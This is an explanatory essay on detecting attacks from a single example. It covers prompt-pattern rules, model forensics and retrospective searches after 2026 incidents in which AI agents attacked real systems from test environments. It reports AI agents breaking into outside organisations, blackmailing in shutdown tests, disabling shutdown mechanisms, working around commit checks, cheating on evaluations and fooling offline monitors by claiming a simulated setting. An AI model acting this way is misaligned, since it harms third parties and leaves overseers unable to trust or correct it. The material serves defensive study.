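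Two remarks that Cohen made after the proof are more useful to a defender with one sample. For any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and for any particular scheme, some virus can get around it. The technician can be sure of stopping this goose program, but not the next one. Later researchers proved a stronger result, that undetectable viruses exist, which 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists beside Cohen's theorem.

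Cohen thought that behavioural detection had the same limit, while Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that blocks bad actions as they happen could not be perfect. They disagree less than it seems, because Evans's monitor needs someone to define the bad actions in advance, and he concedes that this is the hard part. Cohen illustrates the difficulty with a compiler, which turns source code into a working program. A compiler sometimes compiles a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition, but a monitor that blocked all such copying would stop programmers from doing their jobs.

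### The same ladder for AI attacks

The nearest equivalent of a file hash is the exact text of a prompt. Matching it works badly, as the threat-intelligence software maker dogesec explains, because an attacker can rephrase the request and keep its purpose. The same prompt may also be harmless in one system and dangerous in another with more permissions. Exact prompts still make good records. PromptIntel, a database that dogesec draws on, stores the text of adversarial prompts with rules for detecting them. One entry from November 2025 links a single prompt to six malware files.

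Prompt patterns correspond to YARA rules. *NOVA*, by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, writing as fr0gger, describes an open-source format that borrows YARA's layout. A NOVA rule can contain keywords, examples of a meaning to look for, and a question for a language model to answer about the prompt, with a logical condition that combines the results. The format covers two rungs of the ladder and adds a model's judgement. Whoever writes a rule decides how much to rely on each part.

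What a defender extracts affects how well a rule survives rewording. dogesec says that NOVA rules still fire when attackers rewrite a prompt, but its own example requires one particular technical word, whatever the prompt's meaning or the model's judgement. A rewording without that word would get past the rule, so the claim holds only for rules that don't require a keyword. The author may have wanted the requirement, because it reduces false positives and the compute the rule needs.

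Roccia has also written rules without a sample. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn't See Coming!* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he complains that Anthropic's report on four cases of misuse left out the attackers' prompts. ("IOC" stands for indicator of compromise, a trace that points to an attack.) He used AI models to help guess the prompts, then wrote NOVA rules for his guesses. Such rules could miss every real prompt even if they catch all the guesses. Only the developer can do much better, because it has the prompts.

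Prompt patterns are in use, though mostly in tools that anyone can install, and NOVA is still in beta, according to its own page. Nova-Hunting's *Nova Rules Collection* is the official public library, and skill-veil, a separate security tool, loads it at installation. Neither gives evidence of how many attacks the rules have stopped. A Cisco scanner applies YARA rules to the descriptions of tools that AI agents can call. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested it and found that one rule recognised only set phrases, so paraphrases got through. Of 82 malicious test cases, 52 changed what a tool did but left its description untouched, so no rule about descriptions could have caught them.

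Some defenders clean up the text before they look for patterns. The design in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) standardises characters, removes extra spaces and decodes common encodings first. These steps undo simple disguises but don't help detect a paraphrased attack.

Matching by meaning is the counterpart of a similarity hash. Software converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. It then flags any prompt close enough to a known attack. An attacker can escape by dividing the work into innocent-looking requests, as the Chinese group did with Claude, and a teacher who asks how the attack works may also be flagged. Mohamed Nabeel of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, presented such a tool in 2026. According to Conference Intel's *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic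 Rules* (2026), it can handle millions of web addresses a day, and in a test on 10,000 addresses it cost 98.2% less than sending everything to a language model.

A defender can write a rule that flags an agent's actions, such as scanning a network and then looking for passwords, regardless of how the prompt is worded. OpenAI's monitors, whose use has been required since August 2026, work partly this way. Such a rule may miss an attack that reaches the same end through different actions, and it may flag an administrator's agent doing authorised maintenance.

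The broadest lesson concerns what the system allows. Brumley and colleagues could specify the unsafe event for an ordinary program, but nobody can yet do that for "the model obeyed an instruction it should have ignored", because language models do not separate instructions from data. Defenders can still set precise rules for the surrounding software, such as forbidding an agent that has read an outside web page from sending data to an unknown address. Such a rule is useful because attackers often use prompt injection to steal a user's data. Microsoft (2025) lists indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in outside content, among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to it.

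Defenders also use isolation, as OpenAI did in July 2026 after narrower fixes had failed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access. He discusses tests in which a classifier approved or blocked an agent's commands. In some runs, the classifier let the agent start a malicious program. The agent then noticed and tried to stop the program, but the classifier blocked that command. A sandbox would have limited the damage regardless of the classifier's output. However, restricting network access hinders ordinary work, since agents often need to download software.

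### Signatures or behaviour?

Signatures take little computing power to run, and VirusTotal applies them to enormous numbers of files. After VirusTotal moved its searches to a faster version of YARA in December 2024, the share of files on which scans timed out fell from about 2% to under 0.2%, according to Portland State University. An analyst can point to the exact text that triggered an alarm and send the rule, which is only a few lines of text, to another company within minutes.

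Their precision matters even more because attacks are usually rare. For example, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 in two public registries. Skills are small packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Sentry Skill Scanner, which uses a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious ones but flagged 937 harmless ones. VirusTotal caught only 21.6% and flagged four harmless ones. If those rates held in the two registries, Sentry would find about 154 malicious skills and raise about 23,000 false alarms, while VirusTotal would find about 34 and raise about 100 false alarms. A small team could check VirusTotal's alarms in a few days, but not Sentry's.

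Attackers also reuse their work, so old signatures are more useful than the tests suggest. One group's templates account for 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills. VirusTotal's recall rose to 87.9% when Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 malicious skills they had collected from real registries.

But that success depended on a single kind of attack. Two accounts had published 81% of those 703 skills, and most of them delivered malware in the same way. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. If the two accounts had changed their method, the high score would probably have fallen sharply. Sharing has a weakness too, because people copy YARA rules from one public collection to another but don't copy later corrections. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues also found that rules took a median of 4.2 years to reach the collections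 that copied them.

Behavioural detection can recognise an attack even when its form is new. This is its main advantage against polymorphic malware, which changes its code with each copy, and against attackers who can rephrase a prompt endlessly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compared behavioural rules with a signature detector, which looked for known products, on AI agents running on office computers without permission. The signature detector found none of the 12 test agents. The behavioural rules scored 0.72 and 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The signature detector was at a disadvantage because the researchers had built the agents without any known product, but a defender using signatures against a new attack faces much the same problem.

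The behavioural rules had trouble with harmless "twins", test programs that did the same things as the agents but contacted a different online service, because behaviour alone could not separate the two. Another detector, which also identified the service, made no errors in most runs, but it cannot detect an agent whose service it fails to identify. A behavioural rule therefore often needs some fact about context, such as who started the program or what it connects to. It also has to wait for the program to do something, while a hash can block a file before it runs.

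Most designers use both. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) proposes fast signatures for known attacks and a language model for unfamiliar wording. But the order in which a system combines them can cause new errors. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined the attacks that one combined scanner missed. The scanner's fixed rules had blocked 109 of them, but a language model reviewed the alarms and let those skills through. When the fixed rules are precise, it makes more sense to let their matches stand and use the model on the rest.

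Speed also matters when a defender has only one sample. Brumley and colleagues suggest deploying a narrow signature from the captured attack immediately, then widening it in the background as the analysis covers more ways to reach the weakness.

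## How can investigators tell why the model did it?

When the attacker is a developer's own model, the developer can't judge how far to widen a rule until it knows why the model acted. A filter that holds deletions for a user's approval will probably stop a model that deleted its monitoring code out of confusion, but it blocks only one way for a model to avoid monitoring if that was its aim.

*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper, calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It counts a bad action as misalignment if the model knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it. By that standard, the OpenAI agent that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on attacking Hugging Face was probably misaligned, though "arguably" leaves room for doubt. Investigators can't count on finding such a statement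 in every case.

### From a transcript to an experiment

Investigators first save the message history and files so they can rerun the event. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a scheme that sorts an agent's traces into five groups: context, configuration, execution, exchanges with the model, and scheduling. If the agent used a live outside service, a language model could imitate that service's replies in the rerun, but a poor imitation might change what the agent does.

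Because a model can act differently each time it runs, the investigator needs many reruns to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, and later to test whether changing the situation makes it rarer.

The next step is to read the model's chain of thought. It doesn't always reflect what drives the model's actions, but it is a good source of hypotheses, and the team recommends reading many runs by hand. In a long run, the investigator can also restart the model from several points to find where the bad action becomes likely. That point can come very early. A reader commenting on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the team's earlier case studies by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, pointed to a cheating experiment in which the runs split into two types within the first few paragraphs of reasoning, before the model had interacted with its environment. One type cheated about 80% of the time.

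An investigator can test a hypothesis by changing one feature of the situation and running the model again. In one case study, Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model blew the whistle in 65% of runs by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance with mundane material, so the surveillance was clearly the trigger.

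That still left several possible motives. The model might have cared about human rights, the law or the investors' money, or it might have thought that somebody wanted it to speak up. Removing the ethically charged content cut the rate to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several features together. The model raised its concerns in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 23% of those to a regulator, even though a regulator could have done more about a human rights abuse than most of the people it did warn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the recipient's financial stake was part of the cause.

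The model's stated reasons would have been a poor guide here, because many appeared at once and the ethical one, which had the largest effect, was not the most common.

Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but it lowered the rate once the researchers had removed several stronger motives. An investigator who tested each feature only once would have wrongly concluded that the country didn't matter. An edit may also remove only part of its target, or change something else by accident. Because of these problems, and because nobody can look up the true motive, the team wants several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

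All this takes a lot of work, and a monitor that raises many false alarms would give investigators more cases than they could handle. There may be too many real cases as well. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The team suggests reserving full investigations for the most suspicious incidents and having AI agents do some of them.

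### The model that avoided a tedious job

One of the six test environments in *Model Incrimination* gives Kimi K2 Thinking a dull programming job. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. The user wants an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) that runs whenever someone commits a change (saves it to the project's history). The model has to install the check and then commit a small marker file.

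The project already contains a great many type errors, so the new check blocks the model's own commit. The model can either fix them all or get its commit through with a workaround that violates its instructions. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs.

The model's reasoning suggested a motive. It often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work" and claims that the model's approach was more proper than the user's. But the model might instead have misunderstood the job and believed it wasn't supposed to fix the errors. The two explanations lead to different predictions, which the researchers tested.

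If the model used workarounds because it was reluctant to do the work, it should use them less often when there is less to do. The researchers reduced the number of type errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. If the model had misread its instructions instead, the number of errors should have had little effect on that rate.

If the model had misunderstood, it should make the same mistake at least sometimes when asked what someone else ought to do. When asked this way, it never advised leaving the errors alone. This is weaker evidence, because a model may judge its own conduct by a different standard. The reader who commented on the earlier case studies goes further and argues that there is no fixed fact about whether Kimi "really thinks" cheating is legitimate, only answers that vary with the framing.

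The team partly accepts this kind of objection. It uses "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations, and leaves open whether a model has anything like a human wish. In that sense, "laziness" is a fair description of what Kimi did, because Kimi took shortcuts more often as the work increased.

The researchers still had to find out whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. They reasoned that if it knew, it would try to hide the workaround, so they let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

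The investigators concluded that Kimi's laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but said they could easily be wrong. Kimi might have recognised the test, found the choice of review confusing, or known that it was breaking the rules and been unwilling to cover it up. The last possibility is quite realistic. In July, OpenAI's agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning even when they were unsure whether their actions were allowed, so openness is weak evidence of innocence.

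The result is useful to a defender even though the question of misalignment is unsettled. A clearer instruction would probably not help much, since Kimi gave the right answer in the third person. Blocking this workaround would help with this job, but a model that dislikes tedious work will probably take shortcuts in other tedious jobs, so a defender should check those next. If the model had instead misread one instruction, the defender would need to check other jobs with similar wording.

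Besides the motive, the team wants investigators to ask under which conditions a behaviour occurs, and especially whether it occurs when it would cause harm. The team found that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, cheated egregiously on puzzles, and changes to the prompt did little to stop it. When the model had to play against a human, most of the cheating disappeared. The team would have been more worried if the model had kept cheating at a person's expense.

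### Alarming behaviour with ordinary explanations

The team lists ten cases in which it believes a closer look at alarming behaviour revealed a benign explanation. Some of these cases are much more reassuring than others.

In the clearest case, models solving mathematics problems switched off a mechanism that was about to shut them down. They had been instructed to allow the shutdown, so the behaviour looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two members of the team, found that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. The behaviour disappeared when a single sentence in the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority, which is strong evidence that the models had misunderstood what they were supposed to do.

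In another case, Anthropic fed Claude Opus 4.5 search results containing fake defamatory material about Anthropic, and the model made up different results. This looked like deception to protect the company. Investigators found that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. The motive was harmless, but a user would still have received invented search results. The remedy is also different from the one for deception, because the developer has to teach the model to recognise real injections more accurately.

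In the blackmail test, researchers tell a model that it faces deletion and give it the means to blackmail a person who could prevent this. Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction, which told the model to analyse its situation and what that meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. Both results count against the obvious explanation that models blackmail people to avoid deletion.

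So the leading prompt accounted for most of the 86% rate. The behaviour is still unacceptable, because the model blackmailed someone in almost one in five runs without that prompt, and a customer could easily give an agent a similar instruction in ordinary use. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests, and its researchers have been looking for new failures in other simulated deployments.

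"Benign" doesn't quite fit some of the ten cases. Claude Mythos Preview was so eager to finish users' tasks that it took risky actions they would not have endorsed. That explanation rules out a secret plan, but such overeagerness is still dangerous when the model has access to other people's computers. OpenAI's agents were also trying to solve their tasks when they broke into Hugging Face.

### When the model suspects a test

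Most of these cases come from staged experiments. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, warns against treating such stress tests as ordinary use, though it accepts that models can take strategic and deceptive actions when doing so serves their goals. Model forensics has the same problem even when the original incident was real, because investigators stage every rerun.

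Singh and colleagues distinguish evaluation awareness from simulation awareness. A model with evaluation awareness works out what the researchers are testing and changes its behaviour to influence the result. A model with only simulation awareness notices that the setting looks artificial, which should distort the results less because it doesn't know which behaviour would look good.

In the investor email study, the model wrote that it might be in a test in fewer than 10% of runs, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers only suspicions the model wrote down. If the model also suspected a test in the other runs without writing it down, the two groups would look alike for that reason.

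The direction of the error is also hard to guess. A model may behave better because it suspects a test, but Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that recognised which bad action a test was looking for and deliberately took it. The newer Claude models in Anthropic's PyPI simulation took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Niblett, Nanni and Rao tested 15 models for changes in behaviour under evaluation, and write that the reasons for such changes are not fully understood and may differ between models. Investigators therefore can't apply the same correction to every result.

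The method also depends on reasoning that people can read, and future models may not provide it. If they don't, investigators will need another way to come up with hypotheses. A monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about a model's behaviour would not be an adequate replacement, because investigators would still have to think of the right question. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude had mistaken its search results for an attack. The team expects its approach to work on powerful systems, with a weaker investigator testing a stronger model in many situations, but not on a superintelligence.

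### Could an investigator excuse anything?

Several motives usually fit the same behaviour, so an investigator who wants to clear a model can probably find an innocent one. Developers have a commercial reason to clear their models, and they control most of the evidence. The ten benign cases are no guide to how often the innocent explanation is right, because the team chose them to show that such explanations exist.

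The team partly answers this worry. It describes model forensics as neutral, but sees particular value in building a case against a model that really is misaligned, to persuade a developer to accept an expensive response. It expects this to be hard because observers have good reason to doubt claims of misalignment, past sensationalism has made them more doubtful, and a capable misaligned model would probably act where it had a plausible excuse.

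A better protection is to test every explanation, innocent or not, with a prediction that could turn out false. The explanation that the model was confused about shutdown passed such a test, because the behaviour stopped when the instructions became clear. If the behaviour had continued, confusion would have been a much less plausible explanation.

However, the team also advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, since the experiment may have been badly designed. This is sensible for one experiment, but an investigator who did it every time could hold on to a favourite explanation indefinitely. In the Kimi study, the prediction that the model would hide its shortcuts failed, but the researchers still declined to clear it, so the caution worked against the model.

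The team also proposes a way to test the investigators. Someone prepares two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and the other by mistake, and the investigator has to write a report that incriminates only the first. In a rough trial version, each model has to pay back a friend whose account address is almost the same as someone else's. One model has secret instructions to send $500 to the wrong account. The other pays the friend, and the researchers then edit its record to show the wrong address throughout, so both records show a payment to the same wrong account. An investigator who always finds an excuse, or always suspects the worst, would reach the same verdict on both models and fail the test.

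## How can defenders find earlier cases they missed?

Rerunning an incident shows how one model behaves in one staged situation. A defender's stored records may contain other real incidents that nobody noticed at the time, and each one found is another sample to learn from.

Retrospective search means searching stored records for earlier cases that resemble a newly caught one. The defender writes a query based on the caught case, reads the results, adjusts the query and runs it again. For example, the technician with the goose program could search the printer's stored jobs for the caption "Honk if you hate Mondays". Suppose he finds two older jobs. He then searches for the picture and finds four more geese with other captions, along with a newsletter from a colleague who keeps geese. He discards the newsletter and now has seven examples instead of one. If the oldest is from March, he also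 knows that the prank began long before anyone complained.

A search query can be much broader than a blocking rule, because a false hit only takes a little time to review, while blocking a harmless item stops somebody's work. Attackers also have less chance to evade a search. They may change their next attack once they learn about a rule, but they usually can't change the records of earlier ones.

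### Searches for older malware

In late 2020 the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network. One early clue was an alert that somebody had registered a new phone to an employee's account. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion, a network management product made by SolarWinds. Since the spring, attackers had been hiding a back door, which FireEye named SUNBURST, in Orion's official updates. On December 13, five days after disclosing its own breach, FireEye published the finding along with free detection rules, some written in YARA. Orion's customers could then search their own computers and network logs for a back door they'd had no reason to look for before.

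SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected update, but US officials later counted only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the attackers went on to compromise. A customer that found the update therefore knew only that it had been exposed, and had to search again to learn whether anyone had used the back door. Some couldn't search properly because their logs didn't go back far enough. In August 2021 the US government told federal agencies to keep most logs immediately searchable for 12 months and in storage for another 18 months.

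Analysts first identified Stuxnet, a worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, in June 2010. A Hungarian laboratory found a relative, Duqu, in September 2011, and the Russian security company Kaspersky was among those that announced another, Flame, in May 2012. Kaspersky had had a piece of Flame since October 2010, when its automated system classified a new file as a Stuxnet variant. Its analysts saw little resemblance, assumed the system had made a mistake, and renamed the file. After finding Flame, they searched their collection for similar files and found the renamed file. They then found closely related code in a 2009 version of Stuxnet, so the system had been right to connect Flame with Stuxnet.

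In February 2013 the security company Symantec described an even older version, Stuxnet 0.5. Someone had uploaded it to a public scanning service in November 2007, more than two years before anyone identified Stuxnet.

The most useful queries look for something that every earlier case must have had. In 2025, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, used this approach to search for malware that calls a language model while it runs. Such malware can have the model write new harmful code each time, so the file may contain nothing harmful for a signature to match. But the malware usually needs a key to the model provider's service and prompts to send to it. SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for these keys and found more than 7,000 files, most of them harmless. It then sorted files by the purpose of their prompts. The malicious ones included a program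 it named MalTerminal, which may be the oldest known malware of this type. This search would have missed malware that needed no such key.

### How Anthropic searched its test records

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched its own evaluations for signs that Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

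Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. All three incidents happened in exercises from Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in those exercises.

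Anthropic found all three incidents because it searched for the result, internet access, rather than the method. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, while the Claude models found the connection already open, so a search for OpenAI's exploit would have missed them.

Anthropic at first reached two of the three victim organisations, and neither had noticed anything. So a developer can't treat a lack of complaints as good evidence that its models haven't attacked anyone.

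Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case, in which an OpenAI model had attacked a real website from Irregular's test environment. OpenAI does not say whether Anthropic's notice prompted Irregular to look, but the timing suggests it did. In that case and one of Anthropic's, the exercise's made-up target had the same name as a real domain. Other testers could search their own exercises for the same mistake, even where no agent has acted on it yet.

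Anthropic's count of three was too low. To disclose the incidents quickly, it had relied on an AI agent to search for them, and the search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling records for an independent investigation by METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January 2026, about three months before the earliest of the other three.

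Anthropic then broadened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents (agents given part of another agent's work) and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

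The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and notes that it still took until August to find a January incident. Scale probably wasn't the main cause of the delay, since Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. Sampling often misses rare events. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have missed all six bad ones about half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

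Transcripts can also mislead a model that reads them. Anthropic tested a separate offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, on the first three incidents. It would probably have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

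However, removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the internal research model incident, the monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Defenders should probably review each transcript both with and without the reasoning, and have a person check any transcript where the two reviews differ greatly.

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly accesses the internet. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that the task can be solved. It wants prompts to give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet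 access may be false.

Anthropic also ran monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to the compromise of an outside system. Near misses like these are a good reason to search for the conditions behind an incident as well as for the harm, since the developer can fix those conditions before they hurt anyone.

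### How AISI searched outward from one alert

On July 28, 2026, while a test was still running, an alarm alerted the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found it acting against a real open-source software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had ended every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

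AISI then looked for the same kind of behaviour in the rest of the evaluation, which consisted of 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. It scanned the transcripts automatically and had experts analyse them by hand. The runs contained over 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 each, according to *AI Security Incident Case* by the security company NSFOCUS.

The reviewers found 19 unsanctioned actions, some directed at real people, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The original alert came from only one test system, so AISI might never have learned about most of the other runs if it had stopped at the first run.

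Anthropic's query would have been useless here because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. A search for internet access could have flagged every run. The reviewers had to decide whether each action went beyond the task, which takes more judgement than spotting a web address and helps explain why AISI used experts as well as software.

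AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and a review of its test design. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most evaluations. Later that month, AISI (2026) followed up with an investigation into how alignment failures had contributed to the incident.

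AISI also began to audit its past evaluations. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, but gives no result. OpenAI also went back through its past runs after July.

AISI had practised reading transcripts in bulk before it had any incident to investigate. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from October 2025, describes how an AISI team analysed 6,390 transcripts for problems such as refusals and faulty tool use, and for typical ways that models fail. General reading like this can find problems nobody would have thought to search for, but it is a poor way to find one bad run in tens of thousands. A caught case lets the defender search much more precisely.

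### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first review found bad behaviour in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found it in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, but this doesn't mean that its testing was that much more dangerous or that the models had suddenly become much worse.

| | Anthropic's first review | AISI's review |
|---|---|---|
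| Runs reviewed | Cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | All runs of one evaluation |
| Reason for the review | Another company's disclosure | An alert from one of the runs |
| Internet access | Supposed to be closed, but open by mistake in some runs | Open on purpose |
| What counted as a case | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any unsanctioned action on the live internet, whether or not it succeeded |
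| Method | Search by an AI agent | Automated scan and expert analysis |

AISI's and Anthropic's counts can't be compared directly because they use different definitions. AISI's most serious cases were unsuccessful attempts, so many of its 10 runs would not have counted under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's figure also leaves out the transcripts that its first search missed.

AISI's figure also has a selection problem, because AISI reviewed those 122 runs after something had gone wrong in one of them, which made a high rate likely. The audit of 40,000 older transcripts would better show how often its tests go wrong. The 10 bad runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. OpenAI reports that even its own model's single bad run used something another company's agent had left in public.

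The tasks differed too. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. AISI thinks this pushed agents towards more extreme methods, though some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in these conditions.

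Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped the summer's incidents together although their causes differed. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests were connected to the internet by accident, and AISI's test was connected deliberately. In his view, their common failure was a lack of monitoring.

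A comparison within AISI's evaluation is somewhat fairer, because the models faced the same two networks. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). The shared accounts make it hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the models themselves.

### How many false alarms to expect

When true cases are very rare, even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an automated reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were known to be bad, so the reviewer would raise about 141 false alarms. If it also caught all six bad runs, only about 4% of its 147 flags would be correct.

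That search would still be worthwhile, because one person could read all 147 hits in about two weeks at half an hour each. The same error rate across 481 million transcripts would produce about 481,000 false alarms, which would take one person more than a century of full-time work to read. A search of that size needs at least two automated stages, starting with one that uses little compute.

Even two stages may leave a lot to read. If the second stage also wrongly flagged 0.1% of what it received, the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first stage passed on would yield about 9,200 false alarms, or more than two years of reading for one person. Splitting the work among several people would make this manageable. A third automated stage could also help, but only if its mistakes differed from those of the second. A reviewing model that treats every claim about a simulated environment as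 true will make the same mistake each time it reads the transcript.

The defender could instead make the search stricter. Suppose a stricter setting cut the false alarms in the first review from 141 to 14, but gave each bad run only a 50% chance of being caught. It would save about 64 hours of reading, at the risk of never telling an organisation that someone had broken into its systems. For most developers, the time saved would not justify that risk, though the same setting might be sensible for a filter that blocks customers' requests.

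Bad runs also tend to come in groups, which makes them easier to find. Four of Anthropic's six involved the same exercise and the same victim, so finding any one of them would have led investigators to the rest. If the misses were independent, a stricter search with a 50% chance of catching each run would miss all four only one time in 16, but it would miss each of the two single-run incidents half the time. It therefore makes sense to read all the other runs of the same test after any hit, as AISI did.

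### What a search that finds nothing can show

In August 2026, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Such a result is more reassuring if the search covered most of the record and was likely to recognise an attack there.

However good the detector is, a search can miss cases if the relevant records were not examined or were never kept. Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because it did not examine the relevant transcripts. A defender who reports finding nothing should therefore also report which records the search left out.

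A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that no attack was missed if the search was likely to recognise one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its records contain one unnoticed incident. If its search had an 80% chance of finding such an incident and finds nothing, the probability drops to about 17% (0.1 divided by 0.6). If the search had only a 30% chance, the probability drops only to about 41%.

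One way to estimate that chance is to include known cases and see whether the search finds them. Anthropic's larger search found all four known incidents again. This is encouraging, but a search with a 70% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about one time in four (0.7 to the fourth power is 0.24). Anthropic also knew about all four before it began the larger search, so the result is better evidence about similar incidents than about unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent that damaged only internal systems might leave no sign of internet access, and the first stage could then have filtered it out.

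The number of runs reviewed also matters. Even if AISI had found no cases in its 122 runs, and its reviewers had missed none, the true rate could have been as high as about 2.4%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another thousand runs would contain about 24 cases.

UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in them without being caught. It adds that it cannot fully guarantee this. Reviewers can count only the cheating they recognise, and they would mistake a model that cheated well enough for one that solved the task honestly.

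A search that found nothing can go out of date. The archive that held the 2007 upload of Stuxnet could have been searched many times before 2010 without anyone noticing it, because nobody yet knew what Stuxnet looked like. When defenders catch a new kind of attack, they should search the old records again and recheck the hits that earlier reviewers dismissed.

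## Can variants generated from one example train a better defence?

If a search of old records turns up no relatives of a caught attack, the defender can still use proliferation, which means automatically generating many variants of the attack to train or test a defence. In the office with the goose pictures, the technician could have a language model rewrite the prank program a thousand times, with new captions and birds, and train a detector on the results.

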